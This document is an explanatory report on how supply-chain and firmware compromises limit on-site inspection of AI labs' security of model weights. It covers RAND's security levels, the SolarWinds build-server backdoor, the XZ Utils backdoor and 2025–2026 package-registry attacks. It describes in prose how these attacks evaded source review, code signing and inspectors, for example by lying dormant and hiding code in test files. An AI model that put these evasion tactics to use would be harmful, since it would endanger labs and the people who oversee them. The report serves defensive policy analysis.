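# Supply-chain and firmware compromise and the limits of on-site security inspection

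## What on-site inspection covers and what a lab inherits from its suppliers

A supply-chain compromise is an intrusion that reaches its target through a product or service from a supplier the target trusts. The attacker alters a program at the company that writes it, a server on its way to the buyer, or a chip at the factory, and the buyer installs the product as usual. The altered product contains an implant, which is hardware or code secretly placed there to give an outsider access or information. An implant may open a backdoor, a hidden way into a system that bypasses the normal access checks. Some implants sit in firmware, the software in a device's own memory that starts and controls the hardware beneath the operating system.

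In AI governance, these compromises bear on how one state (the verifying state) could check whether AI developers operating in another (the host state) guard their models well. The obvious method is on-site inspection, in which outsiders go to a lab and examine its premises, equipment, records and staff practices.

### Why one state would inspect another's labs

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, compares the cost of making a model with the cost of using a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, while running a model of that kind costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief can also remove the safety training and use the model without being monitored.

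Two states that agree to limit dangerous AI work depend on each other's security. If a third government or a criminal group steals the model weights from the less secure lab, it acquires what the two states had agreed to contain, possibly without either of them knowing.

No agreement of this kind is in force, but researchers have published proposals for verifying AI agreements more generally. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Inspectors at a developer would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. The methods are mainly meant to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, though data-centre inspectors would also check compliance with security agreements.

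*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closer to addressing theft. It argues that the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights at a few monitored sites, under security that can withstand even the developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows two measures from the International Atomic Energy Agency, cameras that reveal tampering and checks for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared computers.

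### What an inspector can see on site

An inspector can use doors, guards and visitor records to work out who could have reached the machines in person. Access lists show how many people and programs have permission to read the weights, and whether a sensitive step needs a second person's approval. The network layout shows which connections lead from the weight storage to the outside, and whether any hardware limits how fast data can leave. Settings on a sample of machines show whether the lab applies the encryption, login and update rules it claims to apply. Logs show who did what, so far as the logging software recorded it. Interviews and practical tests show whether staff follow the written procedures day to day.

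Most of what an on-site inspection covers appears in RAND's lists of recommended measures, and it is useful. RAND counts 38 routes by which an attacker could steal weights, including badly configured systems and extra, less secure copies of the data. A competent inspector has a fair chance of finding either. Logs may be less useful, however. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* cautions that monitoring methods from office computing may be infeasible at the data rates of an AI cluster.

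RAND recommends that labs frequently compare their running systems with a "gold image", a stored copy of the approved configuration. A mismatch shows that something changed after the lab made the copy. But the comparison won't reveal tampering by a supplier before the product arrived, because the gold image contains the same alteration.

### One server, from chip design to software update

AI data-centre hardware comes from dozens of suppliers, according to the trade magazine ICT Today (2026), and the software contains open-source components throughout.

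An AI accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic, begins as a design file. Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used accelerators, while Google and Amazon design their own. Anyone who can edit the file can add a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuit. The file then goes to a fabrication plant, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, where other people could make such a change. The plant also has its own suppliers. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by a British innovation company and an Oxford University centre, mentions a 2018 ransomware attack on TSMC that came through an outside IT provider.

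Packaging joins the finished chip to stacks of fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and the American firm Micron. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta with plants in several countries, then mount the accelerators on circuit boards alongside processors, network cards and storage controllers. The board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Some data-centre components still come from China. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, which interviewed or consulted 21 security experts, calls these components especially risky and adds that parts made elsewhere may also be susceptible.

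Many of these parts come with their makers' firmware, so code from several companies in several countries runs beneath the operating system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ranks firmware threats among the most significant that AI data centres face.

The finished server then passes through freight companies, warehouses and customs offices. Interdiction, in which someone intercepts the goods, alters them and sends them on, happens at this stage. Installation is the first step that happens at the site the inspector will later visit, and the installers may work for a cloud company or a data-centre landlord rather than the lab.

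A server receives new software for as long as it runs. Its operating system, drivers and machine-learning libraries come from companies and volunteer projects around the world. A vendor produces each release on its build system, the computers and programs that turn source code into finished software. The vendor then signs the release with a cryptographic key, a step called code signing. The signature shows that the file came from the holder of that key and has not changed since, which protects it on the way to the lab, but does not show that the file was sound when the vendor signed it.

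The United States and China are the most likely parties to a serious agreement, and both have companies in this supply chain. A state that inspects a rival's lab may therefore also be well placed to tamper with the lab's equipment, and the rival will know this.

### Accidents and implants

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, and most arise from ordinary mistakes rather than sabotage. RAND's example is Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, which is software that protects much of the internet's traffic. Attackers reportedly used it for months before its disclosure in 2014, and many systems stayed vulnerable long after a fix was available. RAND counts almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities in the most critical category over a decade, so a capable attacker often won't need an implant.

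The distinction matters to an inspector mainly because the two cases need different remedies. A lab that has ignored a published patch is negligent and should install it. A lab with an implant may have followed every rule, and it cannot simply rely on another update from the same supplier, whose systems may be the source of the implant. The two cases are hard to tell apart because a careful attacker can write a backdoor that looks like a programming error, so finding one does not prove intent.

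### The argument against relying on the site alone

An inspector cannot directly see the code running on a server, so they query the server and rely on one of its components to answer. The most rigorous form of this is attestation, in which a device signs a report of the firmware and software it has loaded, and the inspector compares the report with values the device's maker publishes. If someone has altered the component that produces the report, or one beneath it, the report can still match those values.

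*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary standard for labs that expect attack by the most capable states, would require accelerators to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. The chip checks the signature against keys that the manufacturer embedded in it. This is a good defence against a burglar or a rogue administrator at the lab, but not against an intruder at the manufacturer, and the draft acknowledges that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can "bypass all other security mechanisms". Checking independently for such tampering would require a reference sample, meaning a chip, board, design file or program known to be unaltered, and the natural source for one is the same supplier.

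Arms inspectors usually worry that a host is hiding something, and interviews, document audits and whistleblowers can reveal what people at the site know. But a lab may not know that its supply chain has been compromised, so its candour doesn't solve the problem. The customers who installed SolarWinds' altered software update in 2020 could have answered every question honestly and still been wrong. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

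An inspection's findings also go out of date. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits examine a system at a single moment, which suits AI systems badly because they change so often. Good security practice makes the findings outdated sooner because it requires regular software updates. RAND asks for moderately frequent updates at its lowest level of security and very frequent ones by the third. A lab that follows this advice will soon be running code the inspectors never saw, but freezing the software to preserve their findings would leave known holes open.

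The argument is weaker in some places than in others. Inspectors can do more than query machines, and Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical parts before use. To steal the weights, an implant must also send out terabytes of data, so a physical limit on outgoing data can work even if nobody has found the implant.

### Supply-chain attackers in RAND's security levels

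RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop. For each level, it describes a benchmark, which is a set of measures that experts judged to be the minimum. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main supply-chain and hardware measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Review a program's reputation before using it |
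| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Keep an inventory of software; hold suppliers to security that matches the lab's own; buy hardware with security in mind |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Run only approved applications; require secure build practices for all software; audit the source code of hardware and validate it as secure |
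| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Make software and hardware in-house or buy from extremely reliable sources; verify key hardware mathematically |

The supply-chain attacks RAND considers exploit the services and equipment a lab uses, outside code in its own programs, and vendors who hold its information. Theft from one of those vendors may leave no evidence at the lab.

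At SL3, a lab monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. SL5 is much more demanding because the lab mostly stops trusting outside suppliers, which few buyers of advanced chips can do. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are, and about the top levels generally. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

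That disagreement is a problem for a treaty, because two inspectors could agree on every fact about a lab and still differ on whether it meets SL4. The levels describe outcomes, but an inspector can only check which measures are in place, and RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Where protection stood in 2025 and 2026

There is little public evidence on how well labs do. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard. In a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she said that, by her own estimate, most leading labs were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. She also said that there was no time to bring the supply chain onshore, so other safeguards would have to compensate. IAPS judged that new AI data centres were not on track to withstand advanced state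 attackers.

Many organisations cannot name everything they depend on. In Plexal and GCSCC's research, 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations that used AI in various industries, so the figure is only weak evidence about frontier labs. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerator makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, which leaves gaps in the chips themselves.

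Security standards for AI data centres are still being developed. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a US government framework for AI data centres. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, and published their hardware requirements early because chip features take years to develop. Guo and Tomlinson report a current lack of established standards specific to AI data-centre security. They describe the hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, but their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the supply chain to a separate effort.

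## The SolarWinds compromise and why customers' own investigations missed it

SolarWinds, a Texas software company, sells Orion, which administrators use to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. In 2020, intruders hid a backdoor in several Orion updates, which thousands of organisations installed during routine maintenance. A few of these customers noticed something odd and investigated on their own premises, with full access to their machines, and some called in leading security firms. An inspector from another state would rarely work under such good conditions, so what these customers found is a fair guide to what an inspection at a lab could find.

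The US government holds Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service responsible for the compromise, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Russia has denied any role, as Fortune reported in *SolarWinds hackers access high level Homeland Security emails* (2021).

### From the first entry to the altered updates

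The intruders probably spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before any customer received the backdoor. SolarWinds' first public timeline, from January 2021, started in September 2019, while GAO dates the entry to January 2019 and attributes that date to the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna. Ramakrishna has written that SolarWinds does not know exactly when or how the intruders entered. The company did find evidence that they had lasting access for at least nine months before October 2019, which puts their entry in January or earlier. The January date is the better one because it came from a longer investigation, but it marks only the earliest trace that anyone found.

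Ramakrishna considers the most likely routes to be an unreported flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or deceptive messages aimed at particular employees. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued SolarWinds and alleged that the intruders came through the VPN, the gateway that lets staff connect from outside, according to Haynes Boone's *Judge Curtails SEC's Cybersecurity Claims Against SolarWinds, Setting Precedent for Future Cases*. Both accounts could be true, since a guessed or stolen password may open a VPN. Once inside, the intruders collected more passwords and watched the company's email and software development systems.

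In October 2019 the intruders added harmless code to an Orion build to test whether a change made there would reach the finished product. Kevin Mandia, who headed the security company FireEye, described the test at a February 2021 session of the Senate Intelligence Committee, recorded in *Open Hearing* (2022). An inspector who took that version apart at a customer's site would have found nothing dangerous, but the stray code was an early sign that somebody could alter SolarWinds's releases.

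The real backdoor followed in February 2020. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the tool of the same name that the intruders left on SolarWinds' build server. When the server started compiling Orion (turning its source code into the finished program), the tool replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST. It restored the original file when the build finished.

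CrowdStrike found that the attackers had taken several precautions against build failures, which would have led SolarWinds' programmers to investigate. Before replacing a file, SUNSPOT checked that it was exactly the version the attackers had prepared for. The attackers had also suppressed any compiler warnings that their extra code might cause. CrowdStrike concluded that they understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote SUNSPOT, which fits with the long period they had spent watching.

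Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June 2020. According to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the release offered the usual "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements". After installation, SUNBURST did nothing for about two weeks. It then gathered information about the system it was running on and, at some customers, contacted the intruders' servers. The intruders used the information they received to decide whether that customer was worth pursuing.

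### Why source review and code signing both passed the result

People who review source code read the files in the company's repository, where programmers store and edit them. SUNSPOT did not change those files. It altered a file only on the build server and only while a build was running, so anyone who opened the file afterwards would have read the original text. Mandia emphasized to the senators that the intruders had changed the build process, not the source code.

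A customer who checked the software's signature would have found it genuine, because SolarWinds signed each release after compiling it, when the backdoor was already in the program. A fresh download from SolarWinds would have matched the installed copy, since both contained the backdoor.

SUNSPOT acted during compilation, after source review and before code signing, so neither check covered it. Checking that step requires compiling the same source on a separate, trustworthy machine and comparing the results. This is practical only with reproducible builds, which produce an identical file every time.

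SUNSPOT was a program stored on a SolarWinds server, so an inspector could have found it there, but not by examining a customer's premises. Ramakrishna told the senators that SolarWinds' way of building software is common across the industry, and Mandia called the attack more "portable" because it targeted the build.

The customers who received the backdoor were those who followed the standard advice to install updates promptly. Senator Marco Rubio called the hijacking of that advice the most insidious part of the operation. An inspector comparing the update records of two Orion customers in May 2020, one with the backdoor and one without, would have rated the compromised customer higher.

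### Reconciling the numbers of victims

Published figures for the number of victims range from nine to 18,000, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 18,000 | SolarWinds, as reported by GAO | Customers who could have received an altered update |
| Over 17,000 | Mandia, at the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing | Companies that downloaded the backdoor |
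| About 100 | The US government, as Mandia relayed it | Organisations the intruders went on to exploit |
| Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds, as reported by GAO | SolarWinds customers the intruders went on to exploit |
| About 60 | Microsoft, as Mandia relayed it | Exploited organisations visible from Microsoft's cloud services |
| 9 | A National Security Council official, as reported by GAO | US federal agencies among the exploited organisations |

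The two largest figures describe how far the updates spread. The 18,000 is an upper estimate, because customers who could have received an update may not have installed it. The figures of about 100 or below refer to organisations that the intruders went on to steal from, a group that includes the nine agencies.

Microsoft's count is lower because the company could see only part of the intrusions. Its president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the attacks took place on servers at customers' own sites and that Microsoft could see them only once they reached its customers' cloud services. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, put the total at more than 100 and mentioned victims who did not use SolarWinds' products, so a count of the whole campaign can reasonably exceed the company's count of its own customers.

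If 18,000 organisations received the backdoor and the intruders exploited 100 of them, that is one in 180. The intruders made little or no use of the backdoor at the rest. An inspector at one of those sites would have seen almost nothing suspicious, even though an intelligence service could have entered the network whenever it chose.

### The Justice Department notices and then buys the product

The US Justice Department came close to uncovering the operation in late May 2020, about two months after the first altered update. It was testing Orion on one of its servers when it noticed the server communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. WIRED revealed the episode three years later, citing unnamed sources, and *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the main passage of its report.

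The department asked Mandiant, an investigations firm then owned by FireEye, to find out whether somebody had hacked the server. It also brought in Microsoft, for reasons WIRED could not establish. The investigators suspected that hackers had broken into the server directly, perhaps through a vulnerability in Orion. They asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code. Contact between the investigators and the company stopped in July with the question still unresolved, and in August the department bought Orion.

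The department spent weeks on the matter and called in two of the most capable companies available, so Schneier's summary that it "ignored" what it had detected seems a little harsh. The investigators had the right server and suspected the right product, but they mistakenly looked for a weakness that outsiders had used to get into Orion, when the intruders' code had arrived as part of Orion. If SolarWinds' engineers answered the question by reading their source code, the files they read were clean, and their answer was honest and correct.

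The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) against SolarWinds gives some evidence of what the engineers were thinking. It quotes emails from June 2020 about an incident at a customer it calls "U.S. Government Agency A", which may well be the Justice Department. One engineer, who had found that an Orion component used an outside code library with a published vulnerability, asked whether the company had developed the component under its secure development process. A colleague replied that he didn't think so. The engineers had found an ordinary flaw, as people who search a large program usually do. It did not lead them to the backdoor, and it may have made an ordinary break-in look more plausible.

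In June 2020, just after the last altered updates went out, SolarWinds was investigating an attack on a customer. Its security chief, Timothy Brown, wrote that it was "very concerning" that the attacker might want to use Orion in larger attacks, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*.

These documents come from a case that never went to trial. A judge dismissed most of it in July 2024 but let a fraud claim over SolarWinds' public security statement proceed. The SEC agreed to drop that claim too in November 2025 (Winston & Strawn, *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*, 2025).

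A vendor's public statements about its security are often all a customer has to go on. SolarWinds said publicly that it monitored its networks for threats, but according to the SEC, an internal assessment from 2019 recorded that the company had no continuous monitoring in place. SolarWinds maintains that its controls were appropriate, and no court settled the matter. A lab that reviews its vendors' security, as RAND recommends from its second security level upwards, would ordinarily see the public statement but not the internal assessment.

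### Other customers who saw something

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, also warned SolarWinds of suspicious activity involving Orion in 2020, as did the US Trustee Program, according to Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024). The Trustee Program is part of the Justice Department, so its warning probably concerns the Justice Department episode already described. SolarWinds could not find the root cause of either incident. In January 2021, a month after FireEye had shown it what to look for, SolarWinds told investors that it believed both were related to SUNBURST.

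Another security firm, Volexity, says in a passage quoted by a reader beneath Schneier's post that it traced an intrusion at a client to the client's SolarWinds server but could not tell how the intruders had got in. It therefore had nothing definite to report to SolarWinds. Several restarts before Volexity arrived had erased much of the evidence in the affected machines' temporary memory. Inspectors who arrive after an incident, or on a date fixed months earlier, would face the same problem.

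In these near misses, each investigator had one unexplained incident, and only SolarWinds could have noticed that Orion kept coming up. Smith complained to the senators that information about attacks sits in separate compartments in government and in companies. An inspectorate that visited several labs and kept its own records might have noticed the pattern sooner than any single customer could. But labs would have to tell a foreign inspector about every incident they couldn't explain, which they may be reluctant to do.

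Still, the Justice Department's case is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on a site visit. The department had a lead on a particular machine, control of that machine, outside experts and a vendor willing to answer questions. Inspectors on a routine visit would start without such a lead, and the host state might restrict which machines they could examine. The inconclusive result also did not make the department more cautious. WIRED infers from the purchase in August that officials were satisfied Orion posed no further threat.

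### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye's discovery also began with odd behaviour at a customer's site, in this case FireEye's own. In November 2020 the company investigated what Rubio called an anomalous event on its network. It realised that intruders had got in, but it did not know how.

FireEye's business was investigating break-ins, and it had responded to more than 1,000 that year. It put almost 100 people on its own break-in, nearly all of them highly experienced. They followed every lead they could find and still could not explain how the attackers had got in. They were left with the earliest evidence of compromise, which was on a SolarWinds server.

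FireEye then took the Orion update apart. Customers receive only the compiled program, so the investigators had to work out what it did from its machine instructions. The update contained 18,000 files, of which 3,500 were executable, meaning they contained code for the computer to run. The backdoor was somewhere in this code, which came to over a million lines of assembly, a notation for machine instructions that takes special training to read.

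Mandia described the search at length because senators kept asking how everyone else had missed the compromise. "There's no magic wand to say where's the next implant," he told them. His team spent thousands of hours investigating everything else before they had reason to suspect the update, which he called the last place anyone would look.

Those thousands of hours are hard to fit into an inspection. Ten inspectors on a two-week visit have about 800 working hours between them, and they would need to cover the doors, the staff, the access lists and every other product in the building. FireEye also knew that it had an intruder. An inspector who doesn't know this has no reason to take apart one vendor's update rather than another's.

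Mandiant, which was part of FireEye, investigated the Justice Department's server that summer and did not find the backdoor. The available accounts don't say how many people worked on that case or how far they got. FireEye found SUNBURST later, when it was itself the victim and kept investigating until the update was the only explanation left. Expertise alone doesn't explain why the same organisation missed the backdoor in one investigation and found it in another.

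Once FireEye knew what to look for, the compromise became much easier for everyone else to detect. Mandiant notified SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, and the government warned federal agencies the next day. Ramakrishna told the senators that SolarWinds had fixes ready within about 72 hours of learning of the attack. Any customer could now check whether it had installed one of the altered versions. Similarly, lab inspectors can easily check for implants that somebody else has already found and described.

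If a backdoor were made for a single AI lab, no other customer could help detect it. SUNBURST went to around 18,000 organisations, including some security companies, and still nobody identified it until more than eight months after the first altered update. After the initial compromise, the SUNBURST attackers already tailored some of their work to individual victims. Rubio said they had used separate infrastructure and methods for each victim they exploited, so the clean-up at one organisation could not serve as a template for the next.

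### What federal agencies could reconstruct after the warning

On 13 December 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected Orion systems and to search their networks for signs of the intruders. This search was far easier than the Justice Department's investigation in May, because the agencies knew which product to suspect and CISA gave them guidance on what to look for.

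GAO collected the answers that 23 large civilian agencies gave CISA. Five said they had seen anomalous activity, 14 said they had not, and four left the question blank or said it did not apply. Eighteen said they had carried out a forensic analysis. The agencies also had to state whether they had enough recorded data to understand what had happened on their networks over the previous 180 days. Eleven said yes, six said no, one could not answer, and five did not respond or said the question did not apply.

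Of the 17 agencies that gave a definite answer, about a third lacked the necessary records. The true share may be higher, because the agencies were reporting on themselves and had little reason to exaggerate such a failing. The shortage of records also weakens the 14 reports of no anomalous activity, since an agency with few logs could search them thoroughly, miss such activity, and truthfully report that it had found none.

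Even the agencies that answered yes may not have had logs from the start of the intrusion. The 180 days before CISA's order began in mid-June 2020, but the first altered updates had gone out in March, and SolarWinds had stopped offering them by early June. An agency with a complete 180-day record could therefore have lost all trace of the installation and of SUNBURST's first contact with the intruders. Officials told GAO that some agencies kept logs for 90 days, some for 180, and others kept none.

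Twelve agencies gave GAO reports on the lessons learned from this and another large hack. Eight said gaps in their logs and network coverage had prevented a quick response, and five said they had needed new tools or changes to existing ones. More than a year after the discovery, GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access to the networks of some agencies and companies.

On-site inspection can help with this failing. Inspectors can easily check how long a lab keeps its logs, which machines the logs cover and whether an administrator could delete them. An agreement could require a lab to keep its logs for several years. The intruders probably entered SolarWinds in January 2019 and nobody identified the backdoor until December 2020, so 180 days is too short. The US government reached a similar conclusion and set new requirements for agencies' logs in August 2021. Longer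 records would have let investigators work out what SUNBURST did, although they wouldn't have revealed it on the day it arrived.

### Finding an implant and noticing its use

FireEye noticed intruders behaving suspiciously on its network and later found the altered code that had let them in. The Justice Department noticed suspicious behaviour but did not find the code. For the reasons above, a site inspection is poorly suited to finding altered code, but it can do much more to help detect suspicious behaviour.

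The Justice Department, Volexity and FireEye all began their 2020 investigations after seeing signs of trouble at a customer's site. None began by reading SolarWinds' source code or examining an update before installing it. Warner observed that the government's own multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had missed the operation, and he wondered whether it would still be undetected without FireEye. SUNBURST was exposed because there was an alert at one site and people pursued it, so it is valuable for inspectors to check that a lab has working alerts and follows them up.

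The unfamiliar outside connection at the Justice Department is particularly encouraging because a lab can block such connections altogether. Network-monitoring software has little reason to contact strange internet addresses. An inspector can confirm from the network equipment that the block is in place, without knowing anything about the software behind it. If the Justice Department's server had been unable to reach unapproved addresses, the intruders might never have been able to send instructions to the backdoor.

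Mandia's account also suggests that good monitoring discourages this kind of intruder. In his opinion, the group cared more about staying hidden than about completing any one mission, and it disappeared as soon as a victim could detect it. A lab that watches its network closely might lose less even to an intruder it never identifies, because the intruder would have to hold back.

But monitoring for behaviour catches intruders only after they have started work. By the time FireEye understood what was happening, the intruders had taken some of the tools it used to test its clients' defences. According to GAO, the intruders generally had access to victims' systems and data for several months before anyone saw signs of a breach. Such delays matter more for model weights than for most secrets, because an organisation can change stolen passwords and warn people whose emails have been read, but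 it cannot take back a stolen model.

The behaviour also became harder to recognise as the intrusion went on. At FireEye, the intruders first stole the credentials that employees used to access the company's systems. They could then log in as staff, and in Mandia's words the only indicator was "somebody logging in as one of your employees". Most employees were connecting from home during the pandemic, so even a login from an unexpected place was weak evidence of an intrusion. An inspector who samples the access records of a lab compromised in this way will find authorised accounts opening files that they have permission to open.

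Orion's purpose made the problem worse, because customers used it to monitor their networks and the backdoor was therefore inside one of their tools for detecting intruders. There is no evidence that SUNBURST falsified Orion's displays. But a monitoring product usually has wide access to the network it monitors, and an inspector who asks to see the network may well see it through that product.

Intruders can also stay inactive during an inspection. SUNBURST lay dormant for two weeks, which GAO describes as a way to avoid detection, and many inspection visits are shorter than that. A host state usually knows when inspectors are coming, and an intruder with access to the lab's email could know too. The intruder could leave an implant idle until the inspectors had gone, and they would find a well-run network with nothing unusual on it.

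## Open-source packages, compilers and independent rebuilding of software

AI labs also depend on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and reuse. Much of it comes from volunteers the lab has never dealt with, whereas SolarWinds was a company that its customers had chosen and could call when something looked wrong. Public code should be easier to check than Orion was, but checking it isn't enough, because labs mostly install packages, the ready-made files that a project publishes, and a package can contain things that aren't in the public source code.

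### How a lab comes to run strangers' code

AI researchers work mainly in Python and get most of their packages from PyPI, a public registry where anyone can publish. JavaScript programmers use a similar registry, npm. To add a package, a programmer types its name, and an installer downloads it along with its dependencies (the other packages it needs), their dependencies, and so on. One command can install a hundred packages when the programmer has heard of only one, and a lab with many projects soon runs thousands.

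A malicious release spreads the same way. The installer usually picks the newest compatible version of a package, unless the lab has "pinned" its dependencies by fixing their exact versions. An attacker who takes over one obscure package can therefore reach any project that depends on it, even indirectly, the next time somebody installs or updates.

In March 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a common way to call different companies' AI models. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains that the attackers obtained the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its release process. An inspector reviewing LiteLLM beforehand would probably have counted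 the scanner in its favour. FutureSearch, the firm that noticed the malicious version, got it as an indirect dependency of a plugin for Cursor, a programming tool.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils compresses files and is part of most Linux systems. For years Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and more followed. One of the first improvements fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

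In spring 2022, people began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a larger role. The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the complainers were probably invented to pressure him. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first official release.

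The attack began in February 2024, 28 months after the first contribution. Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in the project's test files. Developers test a compression program on sample files, including damaged ones, and nobody expects to be able to read them. The files with the backdoor did nothing by themselves. The script that extracted the backdoor and built it into the program was only in the release file, the archive from which Linux distributions (organisations that assemble complete Linux operating systems) build their packages.

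Anyone reading the public source code would therefore have missed the script. It was not suspicious in the release file either, because many projects generate extra build scripts when they prepare a release. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* asked why projects ship release files with contents that are not in their source code, and why distributions build from them.

The backdoor targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. SSH does not use XZ, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to work with another system component that did. Through the backdoor, the attacker could run commands on a server without logging in.

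Andres Freund, a programmer who described himself as "not a security researcher", found the XZ backdoor by accident after noticing that SSH logins on his test machines were using a lot of processor time. A tool that checks how programs use memory had also been giving errors. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of XZ and 0.3 seconds without it. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the affected versions had reached few distributions, mostly in pre-release form.

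An inspector who visited a lab on 22 March 2024 would most likely have found an older, clean version of XZ, because most servers run stable releases of Linux. If some machines ran Debian's testing version, which had included the backdoor since 5 March, the inspector would have seen a recent package from the official source. The release it came from was properly signed because Jia Tan controlled the key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in *Re* on the day of the disclosure. Lists of known vulnerabilities had no entry for the backdoor. Background research on the project would have found a conscientious maintainer with more than two years of useful work.

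There were a few public clues. Users of Red Hat's distributions had been reporting memory errors since 4 March, but Jia Tan had answered with a supposed fix on 8 March, so anyone reading the record would have seen a problem and a prompt response. Comparing the release file with the public source would have revealed the extra script, but among legitimate differences. The clearest sign was the half-second delay at login, which no inspection procedure would have measured.

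### Package attacks on AI developers in 2025 and 2026

More recent package attacks have been faster and cruder than the XZ attack. Many involve Shai-Hulud, a worm that first spread through npm in September 2025, or copies of it. The worm steals the credentials programmers use to publish packages, then publishes infected versions of their packages, spreading to other programmers who install them.

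OpenAI reported two such incidents within six weeks. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) says the attackers are believed to have links to North Korea. An automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. The process had access to the certificate that marks an application as genuinely OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

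The second attack, on 11 May, came through TanStack, a family of npm packages for building websites. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of Mistral, the French AI developer. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from code repositories those employees could open. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property or production systems. This is the company's own account, although it had hired an outside forensics firm.

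These incidents are more encouraging for inspectors than SolarWinds or XZ. OpenAI traced the first to a misconfigured signing process, which did not pin the exact version of one of its tools and set no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age makes the installer ignore versions published in the last few days, which gives others time to discover a malicious one. OpenAI then began introducing this setting across the company, but the two devices affected in May did not have it yet. An inspector who checked a sample of machines could have found that the setting was missing, provided the sample included ordinary staff laptops and app-signing systems as well as the servers that hold model weights.

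A minimum age works well because registries now remove many malicious packages quickly. When attackers took over Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026, PyPI removed their first version after 31 minutes, as TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports. Two minutes later, the attackers uploaded a second version, which stayed up for about eight minutes. By contrast, the first XZ release with the backdoor had been available for almost five weeks when Freund exposed it. A waiting period long enough to stop that attack would also delay urgent security fixes.

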